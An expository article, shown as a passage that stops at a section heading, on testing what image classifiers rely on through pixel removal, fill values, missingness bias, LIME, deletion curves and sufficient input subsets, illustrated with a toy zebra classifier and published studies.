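# Testing what image classifiers rely on: pixel removal and concept links between classes

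## What counts as a causal test of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "crossword". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of example pictures. The trained network can be very accurate without anyone knowing what in a picture its labels depend on. A network that labels wolves correctly may respond to the animal, or to the snow that often appears in photographs of wolves. Researchers try to find out by changing the picture and recording what happens to the prediction.

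### From pixels to a label

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers. In a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2026) uses the example of a 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into 10 raw scores, called logits, one for each class.

The simplest classifier computes logits from pixels in one step, by multiplying the pixel values by learned weights and adding up the results. A deep network takes many steps, called layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is about language models, but its notation fits image networks equally well. In it, the image is a(0), layer 1 computes a(1) from a(0), layer 2 computes a(2) from a(1), and so on up to the last layer, L. In a classifier, the last layer's output, a(L), is the list of logits. The numbers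 a layer produces for a given image are its activations.

The label is the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, often called confidence, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. A class can therefore lose probability either because its own logit falls or because another class's logit rises.

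### Observing and intervening

The claim that a network calls an image a wolf because of the snow is a causal hypothesis. It implies that removing the snow and changing nothing else would lower the wolf logit. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), for which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After the students also saw which parts of each image weighed most in the prediction, 25 mentioned it.

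The pattern across those 60 photographs is an observation, and the words "or light background" show its weakness. Snow is bright and usually lies low in the frame, so photographs of snow cannot separate the effect of its texture from that of its brightness. Brightness is therefore a possible confounder, a property that occurs together with the one under test and may be what the classifier uses. An intervention could separate the two, such as painting the ground in a husky photograph a smooth pale grey and checking whether the label changes to "wolf".

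Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with an algorithm that has two inputs. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two are always equal in the data, and the algorithm outputs the value of the first. In the observed data, the average output is 1 when the second input is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so the second input appears to determine the output. But if we set the second input by hand and let the first vary as before, the average output is one half either way. Mistaking this correlation for reliance can also distort Shapley values, which are widely used to divide a prediction among its inputs. The unused second input gets a score of plus or minus one quarter if missing inputs are filled in using the observed correlation, and zero if they vary independently of the known inputs.

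Janzing and colleagues also distinguish an object's true features from the numbers the algorithm receives as input. A causal test of a classifier concerns these inputs. For example, a classifier's output may depend on snow in an image even though snow does not make an animal a wolf.

Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to explain which claims each kind of evidence supports. If snow and the label "wolf" appear together across many photographs, that supports a claim of association. If an edit to an image changes the classifier's output, that supports a claim about the effect of that edit on the inputs the analyst tried.

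### Necessity and sufficiency

Most interventions on images take one of two forms. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both for a set of pixels, given a fill value that replaces the pixels the analyst removes. Their experiments use a fill value of zero.

- **Necessity test:** replace the chosen pixels with the fill value and keep the rest of the image. The pixels were necessary if the label changes.
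- **Sufficiency test:** keep the chosen pixels and replace everything else. The pixels are sufficient if the label stays.

A looser kind of sufficiency test inserts the feature into a different picture. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tried both removal and insertion on a classifier of horses, cars and other everyday subjects. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that does not use a neural network. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset had a source tag, a line of text in the corner crediting the photograph. Cutting the tag out significantly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

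The team made the same cut on a neural network that they had fine-tuned on the same dataset, and its output stayed virtually unchanged. Both models had met the same coincidence of tags and horses, and only one had come to depend on it, which no count of tags in the dataset could have revealed. (The neural network had an oddity of its own: its output for aeroplanes depended strongly on how the researchers padded the picture's borders to make it square.)

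These results are narrower than the words "necessary" and "sufficient" suggest. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag cannot have been necessary for the class as a whole. Lapuschkin and colleagues found other features that led the Fisher vector model to predict "horse", including wooden hurdles. The Ferrari was still in the picture when the tag changed the prediction to "horse", so the tag was sufficient in that setting but was not shown to be sufficient alone.

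### Exact edits to pixels, approximate edits to concepts

An intervention on a pixel is exact, because the analyst can overwrite its stored value and run the network again without changing any other pixel. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) defend this point in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* against the objection that pixels depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other because the same object in the world produced them, but covering one does not change the value of the next. Since the pixels fully determine the output, comparing the outputs before and after an edit once is enough to show how that edit changed the output for that image.

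An analyst can change a pixel by overwriting its stored number, but a concept such as snow has no stored number to overwrite. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a causal chain in which concepts such as objects, background and lighting produce the image, and the image produces the output. The link from image to output is the network, which the analyst can run at will. The link from concepts to image is the world and the camera. To remove snow properly from a photograph of a wolf, the analyst would have to retake it with the same wolf in the same pose and no snow, which would also change the light on the wolf's belly. An analyst who has only the finished photograph must decide which pixels count as snow and what to replace them with, and the network may respond differently to grass than to flat grey.

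Some concepts cannot be edited by cutting and pasting. Goyal and colleagues ask how to measure the effect of a doctor's sex on a classifier for "doctor". The ideal edit would replace every male doctor with a female one in the same clothes and position. They approximate such edits with a generative model, a network trained to produce images, and warn that it can introduce the very correlation under study, for instance by adding cars when asked for bicycles. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to this approach on similar grounds. It uses one black box to explain another, which makes it hard to tell whether a new prediction reflects the classifier or the generator. A test result therefore describes the classifier's response to the edited pixels exactly, but how well it describes the response to snow depends on the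 quality of the edit.

### A toy zebra classifier

Even an exact edit can mislead, and a classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how. It receives three regions, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (fully visible). Regions x1 and x2 are patches of stripes and x3 is grass. The classifier knows two classes:

zebra logit = 4 · max(x1, x2) + x3 − 2

crossword logit = 1.5 × the number of regions set to zero

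The crossword rule represents missingness bias, a change in prediction that the fill value itself causes. In this example, black squares look a little like a crossword grid. These are all the possible results of blacking out regions, with the probabilities computed from the logits.

| Regions set to zero | Zebra logit | Crossword logit | Label | Probability of zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | zebra | 95% |
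| x1 | 3 | 1.5 | zebra | 82% |
| x2 | 3 | 1.5 | zebra | 82% |
| x3 | 2 | 1.5 | zebra | 62% |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | 3 | crossword | 27% |
| x2 and x3 | 2 | 3 | crossword | 27% |
| x1 and x2 | −1 | 3 | crossword | 2% |
| all | −2 | 4.5 | crossword | 0.2% |

Blacking out x1 alone leaves the zebra logit at 3, so an analyst who tests one region at a time would conclude that this stripe patch does nothing. The formula does use x1, but x2 duplicates it and is enough to keep the logit at 3. Grass has a quarter of the weight of stripes, yet it looks like the most important region because it is the only one whose removal lowers the logit on its own. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the same problem in a small network with two inputs, where changing either input from 1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

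Real networks have duplicates too. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 photographs into a grid of 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence of VGG, a standard image network of the time. Between 11% and 18% of the photographs, depending on the search method, had two or more such groups with no patch in common. The searches covered only some of the possible combinations, so the true share may be higher. Blacking out one sufficient group in such a photograph leaves another in place. The remedy is to remove regions in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three regions to more than 500 trillion for 49 patches.

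Blacking out x1 and x3 changes the label to "crossword", although a full patch of stripes is still visible. The zebra logit falls only from 3 to 2, and the label changes mainly because the crossword logit rises from 0 to 3. Blacking out x1 and x2 also changes the label, but in that case the zebra logit falls to −1. The labels alone don't show this difference between the two tests.

The full column of labels is even more misleading. The label is "zebra" whenever at most one region is black and "crossword" whenever two or more are. Any two regions pass the sufficiency test and no single region does, so stripes and grass appear interchangeable. A classifier that ignored stripes and counted black squares would produce the same eight labels. The probabilities are more informative, but they combine changes in the zebra logit with changes in the crossword logit. Blacking out x1 lowers the probability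 of zebra from 95% to 82% entirely because the crossword logit rises, though the drop could be mistaken for evidence that the patch supported "zebra". Only the separate logits show that removing both stripe patches lowers the zebra logit by 4 points, removing grass lowers it by 1, and removing a single stripe patch doesn't change it.

Kelly and Chockler found that a set of pixels can preserve the label given by ResNet-50, another widely used image network, even when the network's confidence is very low. ResNet-50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels passed the sufficiency test for "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04, which was still the highest score of any class because the network spreads its probability over 1,000 classes. In a photograph of a ladybird, they found a sufficient set of pixels, then restored at most 20 more. The label changed to a young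 newt, though the complete photograph gives "ladybird". They therefore add a confidence threshold to their definitions, so that a set of pixels has to preserve a chosen share of the original score as well as the label.

Even a complete table of logits does not determine the formula. Replacing 4 · max(x1, x2) with 4 · (x1 + x2 − x1 · x2) leaves every row the same, because the two rules differ only at values between black and fully visible. With both stripe patches dimmed to 0.5 and the grass unchanged, the zebra logit is 1 under the original rule and 2 under the replacement. An experimenter who only blacks out whole regions cannot tell which rule the classifier follows.

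### Two families of method

Methods for finding out what a classifier uses fall broadly into two families. One changes images by blacking out, deleting or inserting something, and measures how the logits change. The other compares concepts between classes, where a concept is a visual property or a group of image patches that the network represents alike, and identifies which concepts two classes share and which set them apart. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) combine the two in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. They stacked six small crops meant to show what ResNet-50 uses for "Alaskan malamute" into one image and ran the network on it. The network predicted "Eskimo dog" and gave malamute a score of only 0.14, so the crops had captured a more generic dog. Six crops chosen to separate malamutes from Siberian huskies raised the malamute score to 0.50. Comparing the classes produced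 the better hypothesis about what the network uses, but testing it required running the network on a new image.

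## Setting patches to zero: black squares, LIME and missingness bias

The simplest way to find out whether a classifier uses part of an image is to cover that part and run the classifier again. Two common methods repeat this many times on a single image. An occlusion map covers one place at a time, while LIME covers many places at once in random combinations. Most networks require a value for every pixel, so both methods have to fill the covered pixels with something, usually black, which means setting the values to zero.

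### Occlusion maps

Zeiler and Fergus presented the occlusion map in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a network finds the object in a photograph or goes by its surroundings. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and note the score of one class.
2. Cover a small square in one corner with grey and run the classifier again.
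3. Store the change in score at the position of the square.
4. Move the square a few pixels along and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.

The stored changes form a heat map. In Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object. They also examined a filter in one of the network's last layers. They had already identified the image structure that activated this filter most, and covering that structure strongly reduced the filter's activations.

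*Grad-CAM* (2016) explains how to read such a map. A covered region was evidence for the class if the score falls, and may have supported a competing class if the score rises. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, covering the dog can raise the score for "tiger cat". The researchers tried six sizes of square, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and preferred 35 by 35 because its map looked both fairly sharp and fairly smooth. But squares of different sizes test different hypotheses, since a small one may hide a cat's eye and a large one its whole head.

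The method can be slow. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, ran their network 729 times per image with a 16-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. The method also misses duplicated evidence, such as the two patches of stripes in the toy zebra classifier. The network may respond to the square itself as if it were a feature of the photograph. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early variant that fills the square with random pixel values, which lowers this risk.

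### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It comes from the same 2016 paper as the classifier that took snow for wolves. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, describe how they ran it on photographs. They divided the image into regions and made 1,000 copies of it. In each copy they switched every region on or off at random, replacing the "off" regions with a fill value. For each copy they recorded the logit of the class that the network had predicted for the original photograph. Then they fitted a linear formula to the 1,000 results:

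logit ≈ w0 + w1 · z1 + w2 · z2 + … + wn · zn

Here zi is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is covered. They fitted the formula by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The weight wi is the LIME score of region i, and the regions with the highest scores make up the explanation.

The formula assumes that each region adds a fixed amount to the logit, whatever else is visible. Networks rarely behave that way, so each weight is a kind of average over the sampled combinations. An image with 196 regions has about 10^59 possible combinations, and the sample covers only a tiny fraction of them.

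The toy zebra classifier has only three regions, so we can fit the formula to all eight combinations (without the penalty, for simplicity).

| Measure of importance | x1 (stripes) | x2 (stripes) | x3 (grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: fall in zebra logit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME weight for the zebra logit | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LIME weight for the probability of zebra | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same, if black regions did not affect the crossword logit | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

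LIME gives each patch of stripes twice the weight of grass, whereas the occlusion map gave stripes no importance. But this holds only when LIME is fitted to the logit. Fitting it to the probability of zebra gives all three regions nearly equal weights, because blacking out any region also raises the crossword logit. Without that effect, grass would have a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.36, so about three quarters of its apparent importance comes from the black square that covers it.

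### Black patches in ResNet-50

Jain and colleagues found the same kind of missingness bias in real networks. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They blacked out more and more patches, either in random order, most salient first or least salient first, and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. Salience is a rough estimate of how much a patch influences the output, and salient patches tend to lie in the foreground.

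For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches the researchers blacked out. Across the dataset, ResNet-50 spread its predictions about evenly over the classes when the photographs were complete. When the researchers blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions became concentrated in a few classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

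The order of removal served as a control. If labels changed only because the evidence had gone, they should have lasted much longer when the least salient patches were removed first. But they changed quickly in all three orders, at similar though not identical rates. This alone doesn't prove that the black squares were responsible, because salience is a crude guide to what the network uses, and a network may depend on the background. The shift towards the labels "maze" and "crossword" is better evidence, since the visible parts of the photographs do not suggest those classes. The researchers also compared the old and new labels using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, most new labels had little to do with the old ones.

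The bias also appeared in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and InceptionV3, and for patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, although it was weaker for very large patches. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random pixels worked no better than black. Blur reduced the bias but leaves information behind, since the researchers could still roughly tell what a photograph showed after blurring all of it.

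The bias also affects tests that remove whole objects. Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects a ResNet-50 still detected. Its predictions for those objects changed more than the predictions of a vision transformer, another type of network, whose input could leave out the people without a fill value.

### LIME with eight fill colours

LIME's explanations can inherit the bias because LIME relies on partly covered copies of an image. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they listed the highest-scoring patches under each colour and measured agreement by dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. On average, two explanations of the same prediction agreed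 barely more than two random selections of patches would.

They then ran a top-k test, which removes the k highest-scoring patches and checks whether the label changes. If an explanation ranks the most important patches first, labels should change after only a few are removed. They compared four rankings: LIME's rankings for the ResNet-50 under test, for another ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and for a vision transformer, plus a random ranking. Removing patches in any of these orders changed the tested ResNet-50's labels at about the same rate.

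LIME's explanations may still have been useful despite this result, because the top-k test also used black patches. Black patches change ResNet-50's labels almost wherever they fall, so good and bad explanations would score about the same. Jain and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. For this network, the rankings did score differently, and its own LIME explanation scored best.

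### Dropping tokens

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides small filters over the image and needs a complete grid of pixels, so even a "missing" patch must have some colour. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes its content and position. Later layers combine the tokens through self-attention, which works with any number of them. Jain and colleagues removed a patch by deleting its token before the first self-attention layer instead of replacing the patch with a black square. The remaining tokens kept their original positions.

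They tried this on ViT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50. Its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes. It kept many of its labels even after large parts of the image were removed, and the labels that changed usually changed to related ones. For the flatworm it predicted "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". In the top-k test, its own LIME explanation did clearly better than the random one. Its explanations were also necessarily the same for all eight fill colours, because dropping tokens involves no colour.

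A transformer trained only on complete images might also respond oddly to missing tokens. To check this, the researchers trained another ViT-S with half of the tokens missing. It behaved much like the original, which suggests that missing tokens did little harm.

Much of the improvement came from switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-S, which does not help an analyst who has to explain a ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for both networks, the bias was already much smaller for ViT-S. Dropping tokens reduced it further.

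### Measuring the bias and correcting the logits

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class for complete and for partly covered images:

missingness bias = sum over all classes c of q(c) · log(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of complete images that the classifier assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of covered images that it assigns to c. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of frequencies, and it is zero when they match. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the covered scans "healthy". The bias is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

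Because the formula uses only totals, it can miss errors that cancel out. If covering patches turned every "tumour" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumour", the bias in this example would be zero. The formula also counts reasonable changes, such as a switch to "healthy" when the covered patches contain the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues therefore repeated their test on brain scans without covering the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. The classifier still shifted towards "healthy".

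Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network as it is and corrects its logits. If z is the list of m logits, the corrected logits are

R(z) = W · z + b

where W is an m by m table of numbers and b is a list of m constants. Each corrected logit is a weighted sum of all the original logits plus a constant. This is known as an affine correction. To choose W and b, the researchers cover random patches in a set of images. They then minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction for each covered image and the label that the original network gives to the complete image. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability of that label), so it is low when the corrected prediction gives the original label a high probability. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which the fitting procedure could get stuck. Since the bias depends on how much of the image is covered,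 the researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction.

They tested MCal on a vision transformer with brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. On one of these datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Replacing black with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097. Making the transformer ignore the covered patches, as Jain and colleagues had proposed, reduced it only to 0.150, so that method's success on ImageNet may not carry over to medical images. Retraining the network on covered images did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. The comparison with retraining is uneven, because MCal had a separate correction for each covered fraction, while retraining produced one network for all of them. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

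On the brain scans, MCal also improved the explanations from LIME and from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The corrected classifier kept more of its confidence when everything was black except the patches these methods ranked highest. Its accuracy on complete images did not fall.

MCal may recover the original network's reasoning, or it may replace the network with a new classifier. The method's design supports the first view, since all the layers stay the same and a weighted sum cannot create evidence that the logits lack. If a simple correction turns "healthy" back into "tumour" for the right scans, the original logits must still have contained information about the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial.

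However, MCal is fitted to predict the original label no matter which patches are covered. For the toy zebra image, the target would be "zebra" in all eight rows, even the one where every region is black. A necessity test depends on the prediction changing when the evidence disappears, and MCal's objective penalises such changes. Its low bias scores also follow partly from the way it is fitted. When the constants b minimise the objective, the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the original labels, at least on the images used for fitting. The bias formula compares nearly the same quantities.

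LIME's fit is linear, so with a single MCal correction, a region's LIME score for the corrected "tumour" logit is a weighted sum of its original scores for all the classes, with weights from W. The corrected explanation therefore combines the old ones without adding any new observations of the network. Sridhar and colleagues describe MCal as altering the classifier. The corrected explanations suit an analyst who uses the corrected classifier, but they may be wrong about the original.

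MCal also needs access to the logits, which some commercial services do not provide. For m classes, it has m² + m adjustable numbers. That is 20 for the four classes of brain scan but about a million for ImageNet, where it may overfit. For cases with many classes, the researchers suggest a simpler version in which each corrected logit depends only on its own original value. Their image experiments were all medical.

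### Deletion and insertion curves

The top-k test can be extended to a whole curve. For a deletion curve, an analyst removes pixels from most to least important, according to some explanation, and plots the class score after each step. For an insertion curve, the analyst starts with an image that is all fill value and restores the pixels in the same order. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the total score for an image with d pixels as follows, where f is the logit of the class:

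deletion = f(without pixel 1) + f(without pixels 1 and 2) + … + f(without all d pixels)

insertion = f(only pixel 1) + f(only pixels 1 and 2) + … + f(all d pixels)

A good explanation should have a low deletion score, because the logit falls early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early. These goals can conflict even when the fill value does no harm. For the toy classifier's zebra logit, the best deletion order is both striped patches and then grass, for a score of 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The best insertion order is one striped patch, then grass, then the other striped patch, for a score of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. The orders differ because the logit doesn't fall much until both striped patches are deleted, but inserting one is enough to recover most of it.

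The fill value can change the ranking even for a linear model, which simply multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose pixel A has value 0.1 and weight 5, and pixel B has value 1 and weight 2. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 0.5, and setting B to zero lowers it by 2, so B looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 2.5 for A and 1 for B, so A looks more important. Picard and colleagues show that with a black fill, the best deletion order ranks pixels by value times weight, as an occlusion map does. With noise, only the weights matter. (They conclude that the largest weights should then go first. But their noise is never negative, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and the lowest deletion score actually comes from the reverse order.)

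Picard and colleagues compared explanation methods on ResNet-50 using 11 fills for the removed pixels, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score depended heavily on the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that favours a particular method.

Insertion scores gave a more stable ranking, but this was not a sign of reliability. The researchers estimated how unusual each image was for the network by comparing the activations it produced with those of the most similar training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was clearly out of distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from steps at which it was still fairly normal. The stable insertion rankings may therefore depend more on how the network handles strange images than on the original photograph.

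None of the existing fills removed information well while keeping the images normal. The ones that lowered the logits most also produced the strangest images. Many were also not neutral, because the network often predicted some class with confidence when given an image that was all fill. The researchers propose making a separate fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations of the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. These fills balanced removing information and keeping the images normal better than the existing ones did. They varied greatly between networks, which suggests that no single fill is neutral for all of them. However, zero activations are only one possible definition of "no information", and the search may not find the best image.

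Experiments by Bin Zaqy and Bent show how a fill value can interact with the photographs. Their network estimates the time of day from pictures of plants instead of classifying them, but deletion works in a similar way. The score is the average change in the estimate, in hours, as pixels are turned black, and a higher score is better. They ranked the pixels with Integrated Gradients. This method gradually changes a reference image into the photograph, averages the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. The score was 7.79 hours with a black reference image, 6.16 with a blurred one and 0.91 with a grey one.

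Each test used the same network and filled deleted pixels with black. About 90% of the pixels in the photographs were already black, because the researchers had masked the background. A black reference gives these pixels no importance because they match it, so the ranking concentrates on the plant. A grey reference gives the background much of the importance, but deleting the background changes nothing because it is already black. Bin Zaqy and Bent conclude that black inflates the score, and they use blur as their default. The high score for black comes largely from the match between the reference, the background and the deletion fill, so it does not show that the black reference explains the network most accurately.

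### Retraining, inpainting and switching off activations

Retraining puts altered images in the classifier's training data. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) describes remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in which researchers remove the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest and train a new classifier on the altered images. If the method has found the important pixels, the new classifier's accuracy should drop quickly as researchers remove more pixels. But the new classifier may learn to use features that the original did not use, and as Jain and colleagues point out, results for the retrained classifier may not hold for the original.

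A network can also learn from the pattern of the removed pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this as a reason that removing pixels at random can change predictions more than removing them in an orderly way, even though random removal should be the least effective at removing important information.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, make masking part of a classifier's training. They train a ResNet-18 together with a second network that chooses which parts of each image to keep, and they replace the rest with noise that has the same average and spread of pixel values as the image. On ImageNet, the classifier was 68.0% accurate on masked images, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on complete images. On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.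 The classifier makes its masked prediction from the masked image alone, so whatever the mask lets through must be sufficient for that prediction. However, the second network sees the whole image, so the outline of the mask could reveal the class. The method also requires a specially trained classifier, so it cannot explain one already in use.

Inpainting keeps the original classifier and tries to make the altered image look normal, for example by replacing a car with a plausible background. Agarwal and Nguyen argue for it in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). They found that it was more effective than common fills at removing the features that distinguish a class. OCCAM, a system that removes named objects automatically, also uses inpainting.

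The weakness of inpainting is that the new content depends on the surroundings. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that relies on snow. If an analyst removes some of the snow, the inpainting program is likely to paint more snow there, so the prediction may not change even though the classifier depends on snow. If the analyst removes the animal, the program may fill that space with snow too, adding to the evidence the classifier uses. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) also object that inpainting introduces a second black box. Comparing several fills for the same gap would show how much the painted content matters, but it would not completely separate its effect from that of the removal.

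Chanchal and colleagues switch off the parts of a convolutional network that process the chosen pixels, instead of editing the image. Their method tracks the removed area from layer to layer. For each position in a layer, it calculates what fraction of the inputs comes from visible parts of the image, and sets the activations there to zero if that fraction is at or below a chosen threshold. When the analyst removes nothing, the network gives exactly the same output as before, which retraining and MCal do not guarantee.

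The researchers used this method to look for minimal pixel sets, which are just large enough to preserve a label. For a photograph of an ibex, they compared it with several fill values. Every method found a set that the network labelled "ibex", but only the set from Activation-Deactivation included any of the animal. This doesn't prove that its set is more accurate, because a network could be using the background. A better test was to paste the sets onto 100 plain backgrounds. Across 150 images from each of three datasets, the sets from Activation-Deactivation preserved the label more often, with an average advantage of 30 to 40% over other methods. When the researchers pasted them onto photographs of other classes, the strictest sets preserved the label only about 20% of the time.

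Activation-Deactivation still uses a kind of fill value, because it sets activations to zero. Zero may be a better choice for activations than for pixels, since in many networks a zero activation means that a filter detected nothing. Some information also leaks through at the edge of the removed area, where filters take in both visible and hidden pixels. The method requires access to the network's internals, and the current version works only for convolutional networks.

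Setting patches to zero supports the claim that black patches in those places change the network's output. It supports a claim about the image content under the patches only if other fill values, or methods that don't need a fill value, give the same result.

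## Finding the few pixels that suffice for a prediction

A deletion test removes the most important pixels and checks how quickly confidence in the prediction falls. The opposite approach removes as many pixels as possible while preserving the prediction, and examines what is left. In 2021, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Amazon used it to show that networks could confidently label small photographs from about 50 scattered pixels. People could rarely identify the images from those pixels.

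### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used a procedure that the same team had published in 2019. It looks for a sufficient input subset (SIS), a minimal set of pixels S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by a fill value, f is the network's confidence in the class it predicted for the complete image, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The fill value is the average over all images, which is zero once the pixel values have the usual scaling. The search works backwards from the complete image:

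1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, note the confidence and restore the pixel.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowered the confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and keep a record of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ.

A 32 by 32 pixel image has 1,024 pixels, so the search runs the network about 525,000 times, which took 30 to 60 seconds. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion runs, so Carter and colleagues introduced Batched Gradient SIS for these larger images. It computes a gradient, which estimates for all pixels at once how slightly masking each one would change the confidence. It then masks the 100 pixels that seem least needed and computes a new gradient. Covering the whole image takes about 900 such steps. The last stage still runs the network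 on the restored pixels, so the final set is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

### Confident predictions from 5% of an image

The team tested three convolutional networks (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. At a threshold of 99%, the average SIS covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. They also kept the last 5% of pixels in each image's removal order and set the rest to zero. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of complete images, and its average confidence was slightly higher than on complete images. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing.

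The search keeps whatever preserves the predicted class, so a successful search almost guarantees that accuracy stays the same. The 94.8% is therefore less surprising than how few pixels the search needed.

Four people tried to classify 100 of these images, which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40% with 30% and 68% with half. People score about 94% on complete CIFAR-10 images. The participants had no practice with masked images, and the procedure had chosen the pixels to suit a network. Their scores show that people recognise little in the subsets, though slightly more than nothing, perhaps because blue pixels suggest sky or sea.

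Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation: finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful feature. Unlike overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does poorly on new ones, overinterpretation need not lower test accuracy. It also differs from adversarial examples, which fool a network with altered pixels, because every visible pixel here has its original value. Poorly calibrated confidence does not explain it, since recalibrating ResNet18 increased its average SIS only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

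The researchers applied the batched search to Inception v3 on ImageNet, with a threshold of 90%. The average SIS covered 9% of the photograph. Its pixels clustered along the photograph's borders, although the object usually lies near the centre. For "pizza", the pixels traced the plate and the table, and for "traffic light", they lay in the sky. The researchers concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

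Carter and colleagues' own checks give a reason for caution about the borders. On CIFAR-10, the original search placed many of ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties between equally dispensable pixels. With random tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the centre. On the same networks, the batched search produced sets concentrated at the edges where the original search had not. The sets from both searches are sufficient, as Carter and colleagues point out, but the pixels' positions depend on the search as well as the network.

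### Training new networks on the retained pixels

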